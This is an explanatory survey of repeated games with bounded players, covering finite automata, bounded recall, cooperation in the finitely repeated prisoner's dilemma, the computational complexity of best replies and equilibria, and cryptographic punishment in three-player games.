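Lehrer proved a parallel theorem for bounded recall in 1988. If one player recalls n rounds and the other m, the longer recall gives no advantage in the limit when log m is small compared with n. Neyman's proof again uses a random cycle, but one much longer than n. A player who recalls the last n moves can follow such a cycle as long as no run of n moves occurs twice in it, because those moves then identify the current position in the cycle. For a random 400-round cycle and a recall of 20 rounds, this condition holds with probability at least 92 per cent. A 20-state automaton, by contrast, cannot follow a fixed cycle longer than 20 rounds. Peretz's *The strategic value of recall* (2012) gives an explicit formula for the limiting value under bounded recall in terms of the stage game, the length of the repeated game and the players' recall.

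The exponential gap depends on the hider's freedom to randomise and the guesser's ability to watch the hider's moves. Renault, Scarsini and Tomala (2007), in *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality*, study players who each fix a repeating sequence in advance and never see the other's moves. If the guesser's sequence must repeat after at most 20 rounds, the hider can use a cycle of 23 rounds with 11 heads and 12 tails. Since 23 is prime, each guess in the guesser's cycle meets every position of the hider's cycle equally often. The guesser can do no better than always say tails, which is right in 12 rounds out of 23, or 52 per cent. But if the hider's cycle has 20 rounds or fewer, a guesser who knows the cycle can copy it and win every round.

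When each state reduces a player's payoff and the number of states is not capped, neither player can profitably use a machine exponentially larger than the other's. Baskov (2019), in *Equilibrium payoffs in repeated two-player zero-sum games of finite automata*, proved that the value of a repeated zero-sum game approaches its one-shot value as the deduction per state goes to zero. This result covers matching pennies, which Hernández and Solan's theorem does not.

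Ben-Porath's argument suggests why. At a charge of one millionth per state, a guesser would never use more than about 2 million states, because the total charge would then exceed the difference between winning and losing every round. If the hider uses 10,000 states, for a charge of 0.01, the guesser is right at most 52.7 per cent of the time, so the hider loses at most 0.064 per round, including the charge.

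### What follows for other games

These results determine the players' security levels and therefore which payoffs threats can support. For two players with machines of comparable size, Ben-Porath showed that the equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game approach those of the folk theorem as the machines grow. A player can punish a deviation with a random cycle of the kind that protects the hider. If one machine is exponentially larger, Neyman and Spencer's result gives a different folk theorem, in which the weaker player's security level falls to the pure-strategy maximin and the stronger player's rises to what that player could get by seeing each of the opponent's moves in advance.

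A larger machine changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, since each player's security level is 1 whether or not a player can predict the other. It matters a great deal in matching pennies with a third action, "truce". If both players choose truce, each gets 0.5, and a player who chooses truce alone loses 1 to the other. With machines of similar size, each player's security level is 0, so a lasting truce is an equilibrium outcome. But a player with an exponentially larger machine can win almost 1 in every round, and the only equilibrium payoffs left in the limit are −1 for the weaker player and 1 for the stronger.

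With three or more players, machine size also affects how well some players can coordinate to punish another. Bavly and Peretz use a three-player version of matching pennies, in which player 3 loses 1 whenever all three choices agree. If players 1 and 2 toss separate coins, player 3 loses a quarter of the time. If they could share a single coin, player 3 would lose half the time. When memory is unlimited, players 1 and 2 cannot coordinate in secret, because player 3 sees the same history. But if player 3's memory is limited, they can follow a joint cycle that player 3 cannot keep track of.

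When the machines are of comparable size, Ben-Porath's theorem shows only that player 3's security level lies between these two figures. Later work on bounded recall has resolved much of what the theorem leaves open.

| Player 3's recall compared with the others' | Level to which they can hold player 3 |
|---|---|
| shorter by more than a certain constant factor | −1/2 |
| similar | between −1/2 and −1/4 |
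| many times longer, but less than exponentially | −1/4 |
| exponentially longer | 0 |

In the first case players 1 and 2 do not need to randomise. If they jointly play the sequence of 1,000 tosses that no five-state machine can guess correctly 60 per cent of the time, a five-state player 3 loses more than 0.4 per round.

Bavly and Peretz themselves proved the result in the third row, that the amount of coordination against player 3 is at most proportional to the others' recall divided by player 3's. If all the recalls are long and player 3 recalls 10,000 times as many rounds as the others, the security level is within about 0.03 of −1/4. No fixed multiple is enough in every game, because for any multiple Peretz had constructed a game in which the other two can still coordinate almost perfectly.

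For automata, the logarithms of the machines' sizes replace the recall lengths. Player 3 is therefore safe from coordination only if its machine grows faster than every fixed power of the others' sizes, so being a million times larger may not be enough. Neyman describes one way to coordinate against a player with a smaller machine. Player 1 repeats a random cycle, and player 2, whose machine is much larger than the others', memorises the cycle and then plays in step with it.

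## Cooperation in games with a known last round

Backward induction starts with a player who cooperates until the last round and then defects. In a game of T rounds, against an opponent who cooperates until the last round, a machine needs T states to play this way because it has to count the rounds. A limit on the number of states can therefore block the first step of the induction, and every later step depends on the first.

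### Four rounds against tit for tat

Suppose two players play the standard prisoner's dilemma four times and player 2 uses tit for tat. Player 2 cooperates in round 1 and then copies player 1's previous move, so player 1's four moves determine all the play. Player 1 has sixteen possible sequences of moves.

| Player 1's total | Player 1's moves in rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| 13 | CCCD |
| 12 | CCCC |
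| 11 | CCDD, CDCD, DCCD |
| 10 | CCDC, CDCC, DCCC |
| 9 | CDDD, DCDD, DDCD |
| 8 | CDDC, DCDC, DDCC |
| 7 | DDDD |
| 6 | DDDC |

Against tit for tat, only CCCD does better than cooperating throughout, and it takes four states. If both players may use at most two or three states, tit for tat is therefore a best reply to itself, and two players who use it cooperate in all four rounds. Choosing a machine at random does not help player 1 either, because the expected total is an average of totals that are all 12 or less.

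In longer games too, a run of L defections against tit for tat lowers a player's total by 2L if it ends before the last round. A run that lasts until the end of the game changes the total by 3 − 2L, which is a gain only when L is 1. Two copies of tit for tat are therefore an equilibrium in a game of T rounds whenever the cap on states is at least 2 and less than T. *Rationality and Complexity*, lecture slides from the University of Illinois, gives the same range. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that backward induction assumes intermediate strategies that neither player can carry out. He adds that both players must know of each other's limits, and know that they know, but the equilibrium requires only that neither player has a better machine available.

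Limiting only one player's strategy can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose that the game has 100 rounds, player 1 may use at most 50 states and player 2 has no limit. Player 1 uses tit for tat. Player 2 cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, but switches to permanent defection if player 1 ever defects. Player 2 gets 301, the most anyone can get against tit for tat. Player 1 gets 297 and would do better by defecting in round 99, just before player 2 does. But as long as player 2 cooperates, a machine with 50 states that has not defected by round 50 never will, and defecting from round 50 onwards would give player 1 only 201. These strategies form an equilibrium for any cap on player 1 from 2 to 98 states.

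Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under any cap on the number of states, because a machine that always defects needs only one state and is a best reply to itself. Capping the size of machines therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain.

### Machines that can count the rounds

If both players can use T states or more, these simple equilibria disappear. Suppose each player picks one machine. The direct argument for defection in the finite game still applies, because the last player to cooperate does better by defecting. Each player faces a fixed sequence of moves up to that point, so the last player to cooperate can defect then by using a machine that ignores the opponent and counts rounds, which needs at most T states.

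The argument holds only because the player knows the opponent's moves in advance. If the opponent picks a machine at random, the player may have to react to those moves as well as count the rounds, and T states may not be enough for both. Any cooperation between machines of this size must therefore involve choosing machines at random.

Neyman stated the result that began this literature in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any positive whole number k, if the game has enough rounds T and the caps on both players' numbers of states lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is an equilibrium in lotteries over machines that gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the cooperative payoff of 3. The caps can therefore be far larger than the number of rounds. With k equal to 10, each player averages at least 2.9, and the caps for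 a game of 1,000 rounds would range from 2 to 10^30 states. The theorem does not specify how long the game must be, however, so 1,000 rounds may be too few.

### Using up the opponent's memory

The computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis built equilibria of this kind in 1994. The Illinois slides outline their construction:

1. Each player draws a "business card", a random sequence of d moves, and plays it in the first d rounds.
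2. In the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in points that the cards have caused.
3. They cooperate for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Each player plays a sequence that combines both cards, and they go back to step 3.

A player who sees any departure from this plan defects for the rest of the game.

With the standard payoffs, the players can even out their points by playing their cards again with every move reversed. Each (C, C) round then has a matching (D, D) round, and each (C, D) round has a matching (D, C) round. Each player gets 4 points in total from each matched pair, so every card earns the same total.

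In step 4, the players combine the cards by comparing them move by move. For example, they might both cooperate wherever the two cards agree and defect wherever they differ. A player who has forgotten the opponent's card cannot copy the right answer, because both players move at the same time. A player also cannot choose a card that makes the answers more profitable, because the opponent's card is random and every combination is equally likely.

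The cards have to be random. If player 1 knew player 2's card in advance, player 1 could choose a machine with only that answer built in and use the spare states for counting. The players also have to repeat the answer until the end of the game, because after giving it for the last time, a player could forget the card and reuse the states that stored it.

To see how this prevents counting, suppose cards have 10 moves and each cycle has 80 rounds of cooperation followed by a 10-round answer. The opening 20 rounds are followed by 11 cycles, for a total of 1,010 rounds. Each player's average payoff is about 2.87 per round.

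The opponent may have any of 2^10 = 1,024 cards, and for each one a machine needs 90 states to go through the cycle with the right answer. That comes to 92,160 states, or about 103,000 with the opening. A machine that also counted all 990 rounds after the opening would need 990 states per card, or more than a million in total.

Suppose the cap on states is just large enough for the plan. To defect at the end against one card, a player needs another 900 states to count the rounds, and can get them only by giving up the states for ten other cards. If the opponent has the chosen card, the player gains 1 point. If the opponent has one of the ten abandoned cards, the player answers wrongly in the first cycle, the opponent defects for the remaining 900 or so rounds, and the player loses about 1,700 points. All the cards are equally likely, so the expected loss is about 17,000 times the expected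 gain.

This works only if the plan leaves too few spare states to count the rounds for even one card, so the card's length must suit the cap. Each extra move on the card doubles the number of cards and so roughly doubles the states the plan requires. A cap of a billion states therefore requires cards only about 13 moves longer than a cap of 100,000 does. If the cap is polynomial in T, such as T^10, the cards take up a share of the game that shrinks toward zero as T grows. But if the cap is exponential in T, the cards must take up a fixed fraction of the game, and the players lose a corresponding share of the gains from cooperation.

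In *Small talk and cooperation*, Zemel (1989) studied a variant with a separate channel for messages. If the players can send each other a symbol in every round, alongside their moves, they can exchange and repeat their cards in symbols while always cooperating. The memory test then doesn't lower their payoffs, and in the example above they would average 3 instead of 2.87. The messages need not mean anything or commit anyone to anything, because their only purpose is to give the other player something to remember.

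In Hernández and Solan's model, each state lowers a player's payoff, and the babbling phase gives players a reason to keep their states. Under a cap, extra states don't lower the payoff, so players would keep them anyway. The cards serve a different purpose there, which is to use up states so that too few are left to count to the last round.

### From polynomial to exponential size

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also showed that limiting one player is enough to allow cooperation. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gives their condition. For any small ε, a long enough game of T rounds has an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε if at least one player has fewer than 2^(cT) states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)). For an average above 2.9, ε is 0.1 and c is about 0.0076. The limit is then about 6 × 10^22 states in a game of 10,000 rounds, but only about 190 in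 a game of 1,000 rounds, too few to count the rounds. The limit exceeds the number of rounds only in games of about 1,400 rounds or more.

If both players can use at least 2^(T−1) states, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, as in the ordinary finite game, because that many states are enough for every plan that responds to the opponent's moves. A machine needs 2^(T−1) − 1 states to have a separate one for each possible sequence of the opponent's earlier moves in rounds 1 to T − 1. In the last round, it can reuse any earlier state that plays the right move, since nothing comes afterwards. It needs one more state only if all the earlier ones play the same move and the plan requires the other move in the last round.

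| Rounds | States that allow every plan |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 512 |
| 100 | about 6 × 10^29 |

Neyman states the general version, which he calls very easy. For every game there is a constant c such that, when the caps are at least e^(cT), the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those of the unrestricted game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's condition does not cover games in which both caps lie between 2^(T/18) and 2^(T−1). An average payoff above 3 − ε exceeds the payoff from permanent defection only if ε is less than 2, which keeps the c in their condition below 1/18.

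Neyman extended the cooperative result to other two-player games in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998). His main condition is that the smaller of the two caps on machine size is subexponential in the number of rounds T, meaning that its logarithm becomes negligible compared with T. This cap can be any fixed power of T, or even 2^√T. As T and the caps grow, the equilibrium payoffs then approach those of the folk theorem, so a known last round makes no difference to them in the limit.

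The prisoner's dilemma with a known last round has only one equilibrium payoff, which comes from permanent defection. Capping the number of states in the players' machines adds many others, including the payoffs from steady cooperation and from unequal arrangements in which one player does much better than the other. The cap gives no reason to expect the cooperative payoff rather than one of the others.

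In some other games, the security level depends on whether the players' machines are of similar size. If the larger machine can predict the smaller one, as in matching pennies, the player with the smaller machine can no longer punish the other by randomising. Neyman's theorem then guarantees only the payoffs that give the player with the larger machine at least as much as an opponent could hold that player to without randomising. The folk theorem's payoffs return exactly if the logarithm of the larger size is also negligible compared with both the smaller size and T.

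Neyman's theorem also requires that some feasible outcome give the smaller player strictly more than the security level. His example below shows why. Player 1 can always get 1 by playing "down" and can never get more.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays up | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 plays down | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the infinitely repeated game, the players can settle on up and right, with payoffs of 1 and 3, because player 1 can threaten to play down if player 2 ever switches to left. In a game of T rounds, a player 2 with at least 2T states can count, and will switch to left in the last round in which player 1 plays up, leaving player 1 with 0 in that round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cannot count accepts such a loss because earlier cooperation has paid far more than the security level. Here cooperation pays player 1 no more than the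 security level, so player 1 does better by always playing down, which takes one state. Neyman reports that (1, 1) is the only equilibrium payoff, however small player 1's machine is.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome with several types of machine. Neyman thought that his equilibrium would survive if machines could also randomise during play. A player could then punish with a single state that mixes its actions, so only one player would need a limit on machine size. In *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010), one player uses a finite automaton and the other a perceptron, and cooperation in almost every round is still an equilibrium outcome for suitable limits on the two machines. Muhammad and Joseph note that Megiddo and Wigderson extended the result to Turing machines of limited size in 1986. For these machines, the relevant measure is program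 length. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* reports a 2005 finding by Lacote that cooperation is sustainable if and only if the shortest program for one player's strategy is much shorter than the number of rounds.

### Elaborate strategies as an explanation of cooperation

The equilibria for large machines are very different from how people play games with a known end. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, object that these strategies are complex and need large automata, so they do not satisfactorily explain why people cooperate. They note that people in experiments quite often cooperate throughout the game. Players who followed the business-card plan would instead open with a string of random moves and then periodically play a sequence that includes defections.

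*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a related criticism of the automata approach in general, that it usually obtains cooperation by "exhausting" the machine with a pattern of play that takes up all its computing power. One wrong move in reply to the pattern also sets off permanent defection, so two people who tried to play this way would need near-perfect memories.

Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, call the result "fragile" because a player with a larger automaton can earn more. How much more depends on the case, but against tit for tat a player can gain at most 1 point in the whole game by counting the rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, that is on top of 3,000 points, and many people might not bother, whatever the size of their memory. Halpern and Pass use this small gain in their own explanation, in which a small penalty for using memory makes tit for tat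 an equilibrium of a long enough game.

The equilibria for small caps are simple, since they need nothing more than tit for tat. But they require that at least one player cannot count to the end of the game, and almost anyone can count to ten or follow a round number on a screen. A cap between 2 and 9 states is therefore hardly a literal description of a person playing ten rounds. It could describe someone who can count but has adopted a simple rule and ignores the round number. Explaining the cooperation would then require explaining why people adopt such rules, and a cap on states does not do that.

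Neyman claims less than the objection supposes. He presents the approach as a way to justify cooperation while keeping strict utility maximisation, notes that the bounds may be very large, and does not argue that it is better than other ways of restricting strategies. On this reading, the theorem shows that the conclusion many people draw from backward induction, that rational players who know when the game will end must defect, also depends logically on an enormous supply of strategies. That conclusion can fail when one player has 10^22 states available in a game of 10,000 rounds.

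That reply refutes the claim that rationality and a known last round are enough to rule out cooperation, however strange the equilibrium strategies are. But it does not show that the theorem explains human behaviour. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium under every cap, so even players limited in exactly this way might never cooperate.

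## The difficulty of computing a best reply or an equilibrium

A cap on states limits the machine that carries out a strategy, but not the computation needed to find that machine. Some of the equilibria in games with a known last round use machines with trillions of states, and the theory assumes that the players know which ones to pick. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, call the number of states a strategy's implementation complexity, and the computation needed to find the strategy its design complexity. A strategy can be easy to carry out but hard to find, just as a safe is easy to open with the combination, though finding the combination may take years.

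Nachbar and Zame (1996) point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every strategy a finite automaton can play has a best reply that a finite automaton can play, but that finding the reply may be beyond any finite automaton. A Turing machine can always find it, so the difficulty is how long the search takes.

### Polynomial time, NP-complete and PSPACE-complete

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work of solving it grows with the length of the input. They count a method as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. A method whose number of steps doubles with every added symbol is impractical for all but short inputs.

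NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for all. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and they are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

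The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y) and (not y or z) and (not x or not z)

All four clauses are true when x is false and z is true, whatever the value of y, so two of the eight possible assignments work. Checking one assignment is quick, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 assignments. NP-completeness describes the worst case, but programs often solve large formulas that arise in practice.

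### Finding the best cycle against a known automaton

A best reply to one known automaton is easy to find. Suppose the opponent cooperates unless the player has defected in both of the last two rounds. Its automaton has three states, and each entry below gives the player's payoff and the opponent's next state.

| Opponent's state | Opponent plays | If the player cooperates | If the player defects |
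|---|---|---|---|
| calm | C | 3, calm | 4, warned |
| warned | C | 3, calm | 4, punishing |
| punishing | D | 0, calm | 1, punishing |

This map contains four loops. Staying in calm averages 3, and staying in punishing averages 1. Going through all three states averages (4 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 2.67. Moving back and forth between calm and warned averages (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. The best reply therefore alternates between defecting and cooperating, which takes two states.

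A large machine can have far too many loops to list. A faster method computes the highest total payoff the player can still earn from each state, first with one round left, then with two, and so on.

| Rounds left | From calm | From warned | From punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | 11 |

With two rounds left in calm, for example, cooperating yields 3 + 4 = 7 and defecting yields 4 + 4 = 8. From then on, every two extra rounds add 7 to the total, again an average of 3.5 per round. The table also gives the best reply in a four-round game, D, C, D, D, for a total of 15. Each row takes two additions per state, and a standard algorithm calculates the exact long-run average from as many rows as there are states. For a machine with 1,000 states, this takes about 2 million additions.

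Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games*, draw the same kind of map for opponents with bounded recall, with one place for each possible history of the last k rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a recall of three rounds gives 64 places and 128 arrows. They prove that in the infinitely repeated game some best reply also recalls only k rounds, and that against some opponents no shorter recall is enough. In a game of fixed length, no constant amount of recall may be enough. The only best reply to tit for tat cooperates until the last round and then defects, but a player who remembers only the last few rounds, all of them mutual cooperation, cannot tell the last round from the one before it.

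### Many opponents, uncertain opponents and small replies

With several opponents, the map needs one place for each combination of their states. Two opponents with 100 states each give 10,000 combinations, which is manageable. But ten opponents that repeat cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 rounds go through about 6.5 billion combinations before the whole pattern repeats, even though their machines have only 129 states in all.

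Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, proved that finding a best reply takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is "difficult" if the number can grow.

The formula above illustrates why. Suppose the player faces four opponents, one for each clause, who read the player's first three moves as the values of x, y and z, with C for true and D for false. Each opponent cooperates forever once a move makes its clause true, and defects forever if none of the three moves does. Each opponent needs at most five states. If the player earns a prize in every later round in which all the opponents cooperate, a best reply has to satisfy the whole formula. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses would require 400 opponents, each with at most 102 states. An efficient method for finding a best reply to any number of opponents, with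 a payoff rule as short as this one, would therefore solve satisfiability efficiently.

Computing a best reply to a single opponent can be just as difficult if the player does not know which machine the opponent is using. This matters because many of the equilibria under a cap depend on players drawing their machines at random. Sometimes a player must risk lower payoffs to learn about the opponent's machine. If the opponent may be either grim or a machine that always cooperates, a single defection reveals which it is, but if it is grim, the player then averages at most 1 forever. Defecting is worthwhile only if the probability p that the opponent always cooperates is above 2/3, because only then does 4p + (1 − p) exceed the average of 3 from cooperating.

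*The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) shows that we should not expect a polynomial-time method for finding a best reply to such a lottery, or even for deciding whether a given automaton is one. Suppose the opponent draws one of the four clause machines at random. Once the test is over, a player who always defects gets 4 per round if the chosen clause is true and 1 if it is false. An assignment that makes three clauses true averages 3.25, and one that makes all four true averages 4. To find the best reply, the player must find the assignment that makes the most clauses true. To confirm that 3.25 is the maximum for some other formula, the player would have to show that no assignment does better.

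Ben-Porath also proved that both problems take polynomial time if the number of machines in the lottery has a fixed limit, for example because the opponent can use only automata up to a certain size. This remains true if the player is also unsure of the payoffs. But the computation can still be large in practice, because the 26 strategies that machines with one or two states can play already give up to 2^24 (about 17 million) combinations of states to track.

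*On players with a bounded number of states* (Papadimitriou, 1992) limits the number of states in the machine that replies to a given opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Finding the best machine within the limit is NP-complete if the limit is smaller than the size of the opponent's machine. Otherwise the limit makes no difference, because some best reply is no larger than the opponent's machine, and the search for the best cycle finds it.

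Suppose an opponent with 12 states rewards the player only for following a certain pattern of moves. A player with no limit on states can compute a best reply with a few hundred additions. A player limited to ten states must instead find a machine that produces the pattern, or something close to it, by reusing some states at several points. Each ten-state machine can be tested quickly, but there are about 10^23 labelled ones, too many to test them all. Limiting a player's memory can therefore make a best reply much harder to find, even though the resulting strategy is simpler to carry out.

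Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke (2024) later found the same difficulty in a wider class of games, where players see only part of the situation. They showed that approximating the best result is NP-hard even for a single player without memory who is trying to reach a goal.

### Opponents that are fast programs

An opponent that is a program does not need to split the formula among several machines. In *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines*, Chen, Tang and Wang (2017) consider an opponent that reads the whole history and chooses each move in polynomial time. No general method can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so they add a clock and have the program defect if it has not finished when time runs out.

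The decision problem is whether any strategy can earn at least a given total in a game of fixed length against an opponent whose program does not randomise. The problem is in NP because a list of the player's moves proves that the total is possible, and anyone can check the list by running the opponent's program against it.

They show that the problem is NP-complete by turning any formula into an opponent. For the formula above, in a ten-round game with the standard payoffs, the opponent could work as follows.

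1. In rounds 1 to 3, it defects and records the player's moves as the values of x, y and z.
2. It checks all four clauses.
3. If they are all true, it cooperates in rounds 4 to 10. Otherwise it defects in those rounds.

| Player's first three moves | Clauses true | Player's best total |
|---|---|---|
| D, D, C | 4 | 2 + 7 × 4 = 30 |
| D, C, C | 4 | 1 + 7 × 4 = 29 |
| D, D, D | 3 | 3 + 7 × 1 = 10 |
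| any other | 2 or 3 | 7, 8 or 9 |

A total of 28 or more is possible exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The same construction works for n variables in a game of 2n rounds, where a satisfying assignment yields at least 4n and any other at most 2n. A fast way to find best replies to fast programs would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. Once the player knows the best reply, playing it is easy, since a four-state machine can play D, D, C and then defect until the end.

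The difficulty increases with the opponent's computing ability. Suppose the opponent can solve NP-complete problems instantly. It could read the player's first moves as a plan, search for a counter-plan that defeats it, and cooperate only if there is none. The player then needs a plan that no counter-plan defeats, and finding one is believed to be harder than satisfiability. Chen, Tang and Wang proved that finding a best reply to opponents at one level of the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of complexity classes, is complete for the next level up.

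These results limit any general method for replying to arbitrary programs, but the best reply to a particular program can still be easy to find. Tit for tat, for example, is also a polynomial-time strategy, and its best reply is obvious.

### Opponents with limited memory

A program that can reread the whole history can use it as extra memory by writing the steps of a calculation into its own moves. To prevent this, Chen, Tang and Wang allow the opponent only N bits of memory and the player's last move. A fixed rule uses these to choose the opponent's next move and update its memory. Many game-playing programs work this way.

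An opponent with N bits of memory is an automaton with up to 2^N states, described in a compact form. With 50 bits it can have about 10^15 states. Finding the best cycle takes time polynomial in the number of states, which may be exponential in the length of the description.

Chen, Tang and Wang proved that deciding whether a given total payoff is possible is PSPACE-complete in two versions of this model. The opponent's rule is a logical circuit in one version and, in the other, a Turing machine that may use only the memory cells that held its input. In the proof, the opponent simulates a calculation that requires a choice at each step, and the player's moves serve as those choices. The opponent defects until the calculation succeeds and cooperates from then on.

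Computing a best reply can be as hard as solving a sliding-block puzzle. An opponent can keep the position of the blocks in memory, let each of the player's moves select the next shift, and cooperate once the puzzle is solved. A best reply then has to solve the puzzle if it can be solved, and the shortest solution may take a number of moves exponential in the size of the board.

A best reply may also need more memory than the opponent. For opponents modelled as Turing machines, Chen, Tang and Wang define size as the number of memory bits plus the length of the program. They proved that for any constant T, there is an opponent of some size S and a game of some number of rounds n in which every best reply has size at least T × (S + log n). The result assumes that a machine able to make lucky guesses can solve some problems that an ordinary machine cannot solve with any constant multiple of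 that memory.

This is consistent with the result that a best reply to an automaton needs no more states than the automaton has. A player who knows the opponent's state and the number of rounds left has all the information a best reply requires, and storing it takes only about N + log n bits. The extra memory is for computing the best move from that information. Counting states leaves this memory out, because the automaton's table of moves and transitions is taken as given.

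Limits on computing power can also create new equilibria, because players may be unable to compute the profitable deviations that would otherwise rule them out. Even without such limits, some programs have no best reply that a program can play. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) identifies the games in which this happens.

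### Why one-shot equilibria are hard to find

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is therefore trivial, and NP-completeness is not the right measure of how hard it is to find one. Computer scientists instead use PPAD, a class of search problems that are certain to have a solution.

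These problems are like searching for a dead end in a building with 2^100 rooms. Each room has at most one door in and one door out, and a short program lists the doors of any room. One room has a door out but no door in. Anyone who starts there and keeps walking must eventually reach a dead end, a room with no door out, because the building is finite and the path can never return to an earlier room. But the walk may take about 10^30 steps. Every problem in PPAD can be rewritten as a search of this kind.

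Work by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and by Chen and Deng showed in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, even with two players. Finding an approximate equilibrium is just as hard if the permitted error shrinks in inverse proportion to a power of the game's size. The evidence that these problems are intractable is weaker than for NP-complete problems, because no one knows how to turn an efficient method for PPAD into one for satisfiability. Finding an equilibrium with a particular property can be harder. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which neither player gets a negative payoff.

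### Three players in a repeated game

With two players, repetition makes equilibria easier to find, because the folk theorem supplies so many. Littman and Stone published an efficient method in 2005 that computes the players' security levels and builds a cycle of play backed by threats. Working out how to hold an opponent to the security level means solving a two-player zero-sum game, which standard methods do quickly.

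With three players, even the security level is hard to compute, as Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*. They assume that two players punishing the third must randomise independently. Their proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points differ.

Players 1 and 2 each name a region and a colour for it. Player 3 picks one of them and guesses which region that player named. Player 3 wins 1 for a correct guess, and also whenever the other two contradict each other, either by colouring one region differently or by giving neighbours the same colour. If a map of four regions can be coloured with three colours, players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to an expected payoff of 1/4 by agreeing on a colouring and each picking a region at random. If all four regions border one another,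 three colours are not enough, and player 3 can get at least 1/4 + 1/48. An algorithm that computed player 3's security level precisely would therefore also determine which maps can be coloured with three colours.

Finding some other equilibrium, which would let the players avoid this calculation, isn't easy either. Borgs and colleagues showed this by adding a "kibitzer" to an arbitrary two-player game. In each round the kibitzer suggests an action to one of the players. If that action would have earned the player more than the one they played, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. There are no other payoffs. For example, when two prisoner's dilemma players both cooperate, a kibitzer who suggests that player 1 defect collects 4 − 3 = 1.

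1. Either player can avoid an expected loss by choosing a best reply, in the original game, to what the other player is doing.
2. The kibitzer can avoid one by naming player 1 and suggesting actions with the same probabilities that player 1 uses.
3. The payoffs in every round add up to 0, so in equilibrium everyone gets exactly 0.
4. If the two players ever departed from the Nash equilibria of the original game, the kibitzer could make a profitable suggestion in that round and break even afterwards.

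The two players must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma they defect forever, although the game has no last round. A program that could find an equilibrium of any repeated three-player game could also find one for any one-shot two-player game, and so could solve every problem in PPAD.

The result also covers approximate equilibria, discounted payoffs and games whose only payoffs are −1, 0 and 1. Borgs and colleagues conclude that, for any efficient all-purpose learning rule, there are games with three or more players in which a player would gain by departing from the rule when all the others follow it.

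One weakness of the example is that no payoffs lie strictly above the security levels, so players have nothing to lose from the folk theorem's threats. Borgs and colleagues answer that each player could also have an action that slightly lowers everyone else's payoff without lowering their own, which creates room for threats without making equilibria easier to find. But their proof works only if the harm is smaller than the error the approximation allows. The theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every game, but leaves open whether equilibria are easy to find in games with strong threats.

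### Punishing with a shared secret

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but dispute its significance. The difficulty of finding an equilibrium matters mainly because players have limited computing power, so a player who considers abandoning the equilibrium should face the same limits. While Borgs and colleagues allow any alternative strategy, however hard it is to compute, Halpern, Pass and Seeman allow only those that a randomising machine can play in polynomial time, and also let machines keep private memory from one round to the next.

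The equilibrium construction assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, meaning that anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can unlock it. In three-player matching pennies, players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to −1/2 instead of −1/4 if they share a coin flip that player 3 cannot see. The equilibrium gives them such a coin flip without any private channel.

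1. All three players follow a fixed sequence of moves that gives each an acceptable average payoff.
2. If player 3 departs from it, player 2 creates a pair of keys and spells out the public one in heads and tails. Player 1 picks a random number, locks it with that key and spells out the result. Player 3 sees every move but cannot recover the number.
3. Players 1 and 2 feed the number into a formula whose output looks random to anyone who does not know it, and use the output as shared coin tosses forever.

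If player 3 could do noticeably better than −1/2 against these tosses, player 3's machine could be used to break the encryption or to tell the formula's output from true randomness.

The shared secret also makes the punishment easier to compute. Finding the best punishment with separate coins is NP-hard, but with a shared coin it is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. The kibitzer argument no longer applies, because it derives an equilibrium from the independent random choices that the two players make after each public history, and players who share a secret do not choose independently.

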